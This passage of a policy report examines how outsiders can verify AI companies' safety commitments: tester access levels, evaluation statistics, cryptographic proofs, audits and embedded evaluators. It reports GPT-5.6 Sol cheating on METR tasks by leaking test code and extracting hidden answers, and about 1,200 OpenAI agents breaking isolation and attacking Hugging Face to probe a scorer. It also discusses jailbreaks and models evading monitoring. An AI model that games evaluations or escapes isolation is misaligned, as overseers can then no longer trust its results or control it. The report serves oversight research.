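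Congress might override the state laws. The White House recommended this on 20 March 2026, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification in their place. If Congress followed this recommendation, American companies could still publish frameworks, but they would again face no fine for breaking them.

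## Testing a threshold without access to model internals

Readers of system cards have to trust the company's measurements. Someone who can query the model can repeat some of those measurements, or make better ones, without seeing its weights. How much they learn depends on what the company lets them do.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the kinds of access that outside testers have received or could receive. Five of these matter most for checking a threshold.

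Anyone with an account can test the public product and attack its safeguards as a real attacker would. Testing this way is a poor measure of what the model can do, because the model may refuse tasks it is able to do, and request limits can stop a tester from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics. It also happens too late to affect the release decision.

Before release, a company can give selected testers an interface with the safeguards switched off. The company might disable the classifiers that screen requests and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If a helpful-only model fails a task, trained refusals are unlikely to be the reason.

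Testers learn more if they can also read the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes while it works on a problem. They may find that the model found the answer but withheld it, or that a broken tool kept it from finishing. Fine-tuning through an interface lets testers train the model further on their own examples while the weights stay on the company's servers. This training can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Testers with full access to the internals can inspect and change everything inside the model.

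| Access | What a tester can learn | Links of the commitment it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether the safeguards stop harmful requests | Control (misuse only); whether a release went ahead |
| Safeguards switched off | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Indicator and threshold |
| Visible reasoning | Why the model failed or refused | Indicator and threshold; any control that relies on monitoring the reasoning |
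| Fine-tuning through an interface | Abilities that prompts miss; how easily further training removes the safeguards | Indicator, threshold and control |
| Full internals | How the model produces its answers; how it holds up against the strongest known attacks | The same three, with more confidence |

A tester needs records and interviews with staff to check whether thieves could steal the weights, whether the company halted training, or who made the decision, because no level of model access can reveal these things.

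The usual labels do little to distinguish levels of access. Charnock and colleagues put testers who have only the public product in a separate class, for no external access before deployment. But their "black-box access" ranges from sending plain queries before release to testing a model without safeguards and reading its reasoning, so two black-box tests may differ a great deal. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning. This was far more access than a customer gets, but it did not include the model's internals.

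### Why failures prove less than successes

One success can show that a model has an ability, but a failure may have causes other than a lack of ability, such as too little time or a poor prompt. Elicitation is the work of ruling out these other causes. Testers can never be sure they have ruled out all of them, so failures cannot show that the model lacks the ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two simulated networks, called ranges, that the model had to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts,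 and it completed 22 steps on average.

The model could not complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control technology. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computing parts of the range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The April checkpoint may have been unable to finish Cooling Tower, but anyone who had taken this as a fixed limit of Mythos Preview would have been wrong within weeks, without any new product launch.

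Results also depend on how many tokens (words or word fragments) testers let a model use. On its set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task and gives the model a simple set of tools. This understates what models can do, but AISI accepts that because a fixed budget makes results comparable from year to year. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. With the cap removed, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have mistaken the budget's limit for the model's. On the ranges, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker with more money would presumably get further.

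Outside testers often lack time as well. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With only a few weeks, testers can seldom design new tests or rerun failed ones. But during a longer test, the company may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one tested.

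Outsiders also can't test models that a company keeps for its own staff, which is a serious gap for thresholds on AI research and for promises to halt development. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR thinks checking whether future models have merely learned to evade monitoring will require deep access to a company's internal systems.

Success in these tests is also limited evidence of a model's capability. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had given it access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. Those systems are much easier targets than the hardened ones in OpenAI's Critical threshold, the subject of OpenAI's later finding about Astra. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so even a perfect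 score would not have triggered one.

### What three successes in ten runs can establish

Three successful runs prove that Mythos Preview could complete the range, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed. The standard way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which here contains every success rate reasonably compatible with the result.

| Successes in 10 runs | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
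|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

For three successes in ten attempts, the lower end is about 7% because a model with a true success rate below that would have less than a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times. The upper end is about 65% because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or fewer times. The first row, a hypothetical result, shows why a short run of failures is weak evidence, since a model that fails ten times in a row might still succeed in more than a quarter of future attempts.

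The intervals for three and six successes overlap a great deal. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, the newer one would get six or more of those successes nearly one time in five, so the rise from three to six could be chance. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement.

Whether the width of these intervals matters depends on how the company wrote its threshold. If the threshold is defined by whether a model can do something, one genuine success is enough to show that the model has reached it. A company that wants to estimate risk needs the success rate, because the expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. That estimate varies almost tenfold between a rate of 7% and one of 65%.

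More runs would help, but a tester needs about 96 of them to estimate a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points either way. At 100 million tokens per run, that comes to 9.6 billion tokens for one range, and the result would describe only that range.

### xAI's limit of one answer in 20

A customer account can be enough to test a safeguard if the company has stated how well the safeguard must work. xAI used to state such a standard. Its framework last updated on 30 December 2025 (xAI, 2025) allowed deployment only if a system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. xAI measured the rate on an internal set of questions developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

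This number was a target for a control, since it limited what the model would answer, regardless of what it could answer. Such numbers were rare. When the Future of Life Institute compared developers' frameworks in late 2025, it found that the other companies' indicators were mostly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests. It also found that xAI had not tied its limits to any threat scenario or specific safeguard.

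Suppose that an outsider sends restricted queries and gets no answers. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the outsider needs enough queries that a model with a 5% rate would stay silent throughout no more than 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The test therefore takes 59 queries, which one person could send in an afternoon.

A model that answers 1% of restricted queries is well within the limit, but it still has about a 45% chance of failing this test by answering at least one of the 59. A tester who wants to allow one answer needs 93 queries and has to choose that number beforehand, because extending a test after a bad result gives the model a second chance to pass. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is above 5%, the tester needs at least seven answers in 59. With one to six answers, the tester can't show whether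 xAI has met the limit.

The arithmetic also assumes that the queries are independent. Fifty-nine rewordings of one question amount to little more than one query, since a filter that catches the first will probably catch the rest. A common correction for questions that come in groups is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. If a tester sends 60 queries in 12 groups of five and ρ is 0.5, they count as only 20. A model with a 5% rate would get through 20 queries without answering any of them about 36% of the time.

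Outsiders would also need the right queries. xAI set its limit for its own question set, which it has good reason to keep secret. Published questions could guide attackers, and the company could train its model to refuse those questions and little else. But an outsider who wrote different questions would measure a different rate, which xAI could dismiss as irrelevant. An independent body could solve this by holding the full set and drawing a new random sample for each test. It would also have to define in advance what counts as an answer and ensure that xAI didn't change the model or its filters during the test.

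xAI also had not specified whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch's critique of the August 2025 version, pointed out. The copy on the forum LessWrong adds that xAI had not disclosed whether it met the limit, and calls such thresholds "near-meaningless". That understates their value for accountability, since a number at least gives outsiders something to check. But 5% is a weak safety standard, because someone who could make 14 independent attempts at that rate would have a better than even chance of getting an answer.

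xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published on 7 April while the December framework was in force, reports that the model complied with almost no harmful requests in chat, and with at most 2% when testers added jailbreaks. Those figures come from what xAI calls its refusal dataset, which may not be the question set behind the limit. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests to a model acting as an agent, the rate was 30%. This did not breach the limit, which covered only biology and chemistry, but it shows how much an answer rate depends on the questions.

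xAI's framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, apparently its latest, no longer sets a maximum answer rate or a limit on lying in the MASK honesty test (xAI, 2026). The company now applies "risk acceptance criteria" without numbers and makes its final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Outsiders can still send 59 queries, but they no longer have a published number to compare the result with.

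### How the scoring rule changes the result

AISI's testers could tell with little difficulty whether a model had taken over a network. METR had more trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model kept cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and used methods the tasks did not allow. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

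METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. AISI estimates that the length of METR's software tasks that models can complete 80% of the time has recently doubled about every 4.2 months. At that pace, the gap amounts to more than a year and a half of progress.

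Counting every cheat as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes gives credit for work the model didn't do, although the ability to break into a hidden marking scheme is itself worrying. Leaving the attempts out gave METR no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

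Suppose a company had promised stronger controls once a model reached a time horizon of 40 hours (an invented threshold). GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below that threshold under METR's usual scoring rule, but above it under either of the other two. A company that defines a threshold by a score therefore has to publish the scoring rule as well, preferably before it sees how its model behaves, so that it can't pick the rule that gives the more convenient result.

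METR considered none of its three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This outside judgement is reasonable, but it depended partly on the company's own numbers. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR wrote that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

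### Whether black-box tests are enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the fullest case against relying on inputs and outputs alone. They mainly argue that a model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Guessing has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out a failure.

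The 59-query test supports a confident conclusion about an average over a defined set of questions. An attacker, however, looks for the one phrasing that works rather than picking questions at random from that set. A model could answer far fewer than 5% of restricted queries and still have a universal jailbreak that none of the 59 contained.

Casper and colleagues add that black-box testers can't study the parts of a system separately. If a product refuses a dangerous question, they can't tell whether the model itself refused or an outer filter caught the request. The difference matters if the weights are stolen, because the thief could run the model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

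Testers with access to internals can use gradients, which indicate how a small change to an input would move the model toward a forbidden answer. This lets them search systematically for attacks, including nonsensical-looking strings that a person would never think to type. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing gradient-based attacks on models with public weights, then trying them on the closed models. Testers can also fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities. Further training on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo safety training.

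Testers with access to a model's internals can sometimes find evidence that it lacks an ability or tendency, which black-box tests can't provide. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users by tailoring its answers to their politics. A black-box tester can only try more conversations, but a tester with internal access could check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If they find no such representation, the model is unlikely to tailor its answers this way.

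Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are still immature. Researchers have thoroughly explained how networks perform some simple tasks, but not how a frontier model would plan a cyberattack. Full access would improve a test of OpenAI's Critical threshold, but would not yet let anyone certify that a model is below it.

Cen and Alur defend simpler tests in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They argue that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, that black-box tests work on any kind of model, and that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The results do so only if the company deploys the version that the auditor tested. Cen and Alur don't claim that black-box access is always enough, and they ask which situations call for more, so the two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests.

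Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, try to answer that question with three levels of access. Black-box access and minimal information might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. A significant jump in capability might call for grey-box access, which includes fine-tuning and some internal data, along with substantial information about the model. They reserve full access for cases such as a step change in capabilities or a deployment decision that depends on the test. They match the levels, from lowest to highest, to three standards in the EU Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

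The middle level of access, which also shows the probability that the model assigns to each word, can greatly reduce the number of tries a tester needs. Suppose a model would give a particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries on average. A tester who can only read outputs needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With word probabilities, the tester can multiply those for the words in that exact answer and calculate its chance from a single pass. Other wordings of the answer would need their own calculations, but testing would still take far fewer tries.

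Word probabilities can also reveal trade secrets. Researchers have used them to work out details of a closed model's size and architecture. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run any analysis they like through an interface but can't copy the weights. A company could also give testers a mock model to develop their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real one. Designing an interface that is flexible and secure is still an open problem, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack the staff to support it.

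By these criteria, evaluators should usually have the deepest access when they test whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a release or a halt may depend on the result. Most of METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was at the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three levels.

### Proving which test a company ran

Better access helps the tester, but everyone else still has to trust that the tester, or the company, ran the stated test on the stated model. Cryptographers are working on ways to prove this without revealing the model.

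One approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof to test scores. The procedure has four main steps.

1. The company publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. Nobody can work back from the code to the weights, and the company can't swap in other weights without the code ceasing to match.
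2. The company runs the model on the test questions.
3. It generates a proof that the answers came from running the committed weights on those questions.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment and confirm the score.

South and colleagues demonstrated this on a sample of real-world models. Their proofs concern public inputs, which works for an ordinary benchmark but is awkward for weapons questions that nobody should publish.

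Generating the proofs is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests of an existing system, zkLLM, on the seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. Proving one run of the model took 388.3 seconds, although the proof was only 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check. If each of the 59 queries to xAI needed one such proof, generating them all would take more than six hours. That would be tolerable for a short test of a small model, but proving the work of an agent that goes through 100 million tokens on a cyber range would take far longer.

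The same paper proposes a much faster method. The company commits to a record of the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens selected parts of it for checking, which takes 12.44 milliseconds. The proof grows to about 3.4 megabytes. The checker sees some of the model's weights and activations and follows only one path through the calculation, so this method provides less secrecy and certainty than the slower one.

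Another system, *NanoZK* (2026), splits the proof by layer so that many computers can work on it at once. The checker compares the result with a commitment to the model the company has announced. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kilobytes for layers up to 768 units wide, but layers in frontier models are much wider.

Trusted hardware offers a more practical route for now. Some processors can create an enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter, and can sign a statement about the software running inside it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used an enclave to run tests for two parties who don't trust each other. The company loads its encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions and marking code. The enclave runs the test and issues a signed record that ties the score to digital fingerprints of the model,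 the code and the questions. Neither side sees the other's secrets, so this method can handle confidential questions. In a further step, customers can check that the model they are using is the one that was tested.

The prototype ran 500 questions from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Schnabl and colleagues report that 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip, a ratio of about 48. Running the model on an ordinary processor cost 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip, and adding the enclave multiplied that cost by 2.2. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second and the graphics chip 202. At the enclave's speed, generating the 100 million tokens that AISI budgets for one attempt at a range would take more than a year and a half.

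Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics chips that support enclaves. The largest models would still be difficult to run on those chips, because the technology the researchers considered could not spread one enclave across several chips. Compression is a particular problem for threshold tests, because a company could truthfully certify a compressed model's score that understated the ability of the model it deployed. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version.

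Users of trusted hardware also have to trust its manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. An auditor could repeat the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers could rely on the result from whichever manufacturer they trusted. But the model and the questions would be exposed if any one enclave were breached.

The newest work applies proofs to training instead of testing, so that a company could show how it produced a model. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) estimates the resources these proofs would need for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. It adds up estimates for individual operations on artificial data and doesn't prove a complete training run. Competing jobs on the same machine slowed the work by a factor of up to 70. However, a company would need to commit to its released weights only once and could reuse that commitment in later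 audits.

Even a flawless proof that was easy to produce would cover only the first part of a commitment, the indicator reading, by showing that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. AISI's 2.5-million-token cap would understate a model's ability just as much inside an enclave, and METR would still have had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Unless a company had to register each test in advance, it could run several versions and publish only the proof it liked best. It could also submit a weaker model while its staff used a stronger one that it had never committed to.

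## Audits, compliance reviews and embedded evaluators

A company's own records can usually show when its staff first suspected that a model was dangerous, who approved its release, and whether training really stopped. A cryptographic proof cannot show any of these. An auditor can check most parts of a commitment from documents, system logs and interviews, without querying the model.

### What records and interviews can show

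Test dates are the simplest thing to check. If the company's software stamps each run with a time and a model version, an auditor can see whether staff tested the model before releasing it and whether they tested the version they released. A sign-off leaves a document with a name and a date. To check a security control, the auditor can compare the people who can copy the model's weights with the people the company approved to do so. A pause in training appears in the computing records because thousands of chips stop working on the job.

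Outsiders can almost never see overruled objections, but an auditor working inside the company has a fair chance of finding them. Anthropic, for example, promises to document every staff report of a possible breach of its policy, along with what its investigation found, and to update its board each quarter. An auditor could compare those records with what the company published. Interviews also matter, because someone who objected in a meeting may have written nothing down.

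Records can also mislead, since staff who expect an audit may write memos with the auditor in mind. The best evidence therefore comes from records made for other purposes, such as computing bills, access logs and messages from the week in question. Someone who writes a memo to justify a release is unlikely to have also altered the chip scheduler's log.

### An auditor's sequence for one commitment

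For example, version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development once the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical. An auditor could check in five steps whether OpenAI kept this promise for Astra.

1. Fix the clause and the version. The auditor saves the text of 15 April 2025, confirms that it was in force in August 2026, and writes down what would count as a breach before looking at any evidence. One breach would be a forecast of Critical in July with no extra safeguards until August.
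2. Obtain the determination. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical. The auditor asks for the document behind the announcement and for every earlier forecast of Astra's cyber ability, then interviews the people who made them. An earlier forecast of Critical would mean that the duty began earlier.
3. Trace the evidence. The auditor works back from the summary to the test logs, checks that they concern the right version of the model, and reads a sample of transcripts, including some that the summary left out.
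4. Test the control. OpenAI said it had begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. The auditor draws a random sample of Astra jobs, checks that the monitor covered each one, and plants a harmless false alarm to time the response.
5. Confirm the action and its date. Computing records show when jobs stopped and restarted. The auditor compares the restart of OpenAI's largest run on 28 August with the date on which someone approved the new safeguards, and asks whether anyone objected.

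The last step would also settle whether OpenAI's two-week pause began before the finding of 7 August, which its public posts leave unclear.

Like the 59 queries to xAI, the sample in the fourth step supports only a limited conclusion. If the monitor covered all of n random jobs, the upper limit on the share of unmonitored jobs, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an audit samples 100 jobs and finds that all of them were monitored, up to about 3% of all jobs could still be unmonitored. With a sample of 1,000, that falls to about 0.3%. If OpenAI ran 10,000 Astra jobs (an invented number), a clean sample of 100 could therefore miss almost 300 unmonitored jobs. The list of jobs also has to come from the system that allocates chips, not from the monitoring team, because a job that the monitor missed would not be on the monitoring team's list.

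For a vague clause such as "sufficiently minimize", the records can show that OpenAI's leaders made a finding, when they made it and what they had read. A safety expert would have to judge whether the finding was right.

### Anthropic's two outside checks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for separate checks on procedure and substance. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could confirm, for instance, that a Risk Report appeared within six months of the previous one and that at least 200 employees received the unredacted text, but would not judge whether the report's conclusions were correct. The policy sets no independence criteria for this reviewer and does not promise to publish the result.

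Even a procedural review can find important problems. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed two lapses besides the late tests and the unproven buffer. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending the policy, which on one reading it had to do. Some of its other tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The lack of elicitation matters most because it can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. This was a self-assessment, although an independent reviewer might well have agreed.

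The external review of Risk Reports goes much further. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights, although the company may divide the sections among several reviewers. They assess the reasoning, state where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

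Under Anthropic's independence rules, a reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company, and the people who do the work may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

But Anthropic rarely has to hold such a review. It must do so only if it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for AI research and if the public report is "significantly redacted", which means that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions are significant. The policy leaves Anthropic to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes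 that its models are below the threshold, it also avoids the review most likely to expose the mistake.

Since 29 April 2026 the Trust has been able to close this gap by requesting an external review of any Risk Report, whatever Anthropic has concluded about the model. This power is valuable, but the trustees rely largely on Anthropic's briefings to know when to use it, and the review may be private.

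Even a mandatory review would probably come too late to affect the decision it concerns. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within another 30 days. The chief executive and the officer have usually approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust begin theirs.

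### A dispute over the trigger

The weakness in the trigger became a practical problem on 5 November 2026, when METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic was developing its models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. He wrote that METR had received benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of their progress, and had interviewed researchers. Outsiders normally lack this kind of evidence about AI research.

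METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the speedup. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the report that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

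Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling, so METR's best estimate falls exactly on it. The policy does not state how confident the company must be that progress has doubled. A company that acts on its best estimate would treat the threshold as crossed or very nearly crossed, while one that waits until the whole range is above two could wait a long time. Anthropic could also dispute the baseline, since its rule compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Reasonable people could therefore disagree with Cotra, but under the policy only Anthropic's conclusion makes an external review mandatory.

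McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a company report on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy. He also accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that what drives the speedup is commercially sensitive and that revealing it would help others go faster. That concern is fair, but METR acknowledged that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. It would be hard to argue that a Risk Report with similar gaps was not significantly redacted.

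### The Hugging Face investigation

METR had already worked inside OpenAI that summer, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The investigators were two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, according to CNBC (2026).

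Their report of 26 August described how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but only the agents' own records could show their apparent motive and their cooperation with each other. The right control depends on the motive. If the agents had wanted the answer key, OpenAI could have moved it somewhere safer, but moving it would do little to stop agents that are curious about the scorer.

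The investigation also showed how hard it is to review such records. Three people spending one minute on each of 70,000 items would need about 49 eight-hour days. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged in their report have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Such an error could hide the most important message, and readers of the final report would have no way to notice.

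The investigators studied what the agents did and why, not whether OpenAI complied with its framework. They could not return for more evidence without another invitation. Still, six days inside the company produced a far more detailed account than months of reading system cards could have. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR later investigated the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems.

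### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Testers who receive a finished model may come too late to prevent an incident. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

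METR had tried part of this idea earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company shared its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular releases, so it could cover models that the public never sees. The companies decided which private information METR could disclose.

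On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company deploys its models. Anthropic's first appointment was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work.

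Accenture already had a large commercial relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture earns money by helping clients use Claude, so a report that damaged confidence in Claude could also cost Accenture business. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the laboratories they assess.

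Anthropic's case is partly practical. It said publicly that it would pay for the work because it was urgent and nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small evaluator that depends on fees from AI companies might not be. METR avoids fees by relying on donations, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, too few to work inside every major laboratory at once.

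The evaluators' objection is still persuasive. Anthropic bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports. The reason for that rule applies equally to Accenture, although the rule does not cover embedded evaluators and a business partnership may not strictly count as a financial interest. Anthropic has been discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money, and the pilots would provide a useful comparison.

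### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones.

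OpenAI disputed this account. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them, and that working closely with independent safety organisations was a core part of its safety work.

The public evidence does not settle who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. A company has to be able to punish staff who leak secrets, but it can also tell them in advance which outsiders they may speak to and what they may discuss, so that they don't have to risk their jobs to learn what is allowed. Without such a rule, an evaluator can't tell whether an employee's silence means there is nothing to report.

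### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI published principles that it wanted outside assessors to follow, including giving companies time to fix problems before publishing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a different task.

- Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
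- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It also intends to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs.

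Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that give Transluce real access but leave OpenAI in control of it. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also examine selected tests, many past transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents. Transluce takes no fee, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce can publish its requests and whether OpenAI refused them.

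Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more serious, because if Transluce found an alarming result about such a model, the public would not learn of it from the report.

Transluce will send its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, so managers will not be able to filter them. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee, which can hold back a launch.

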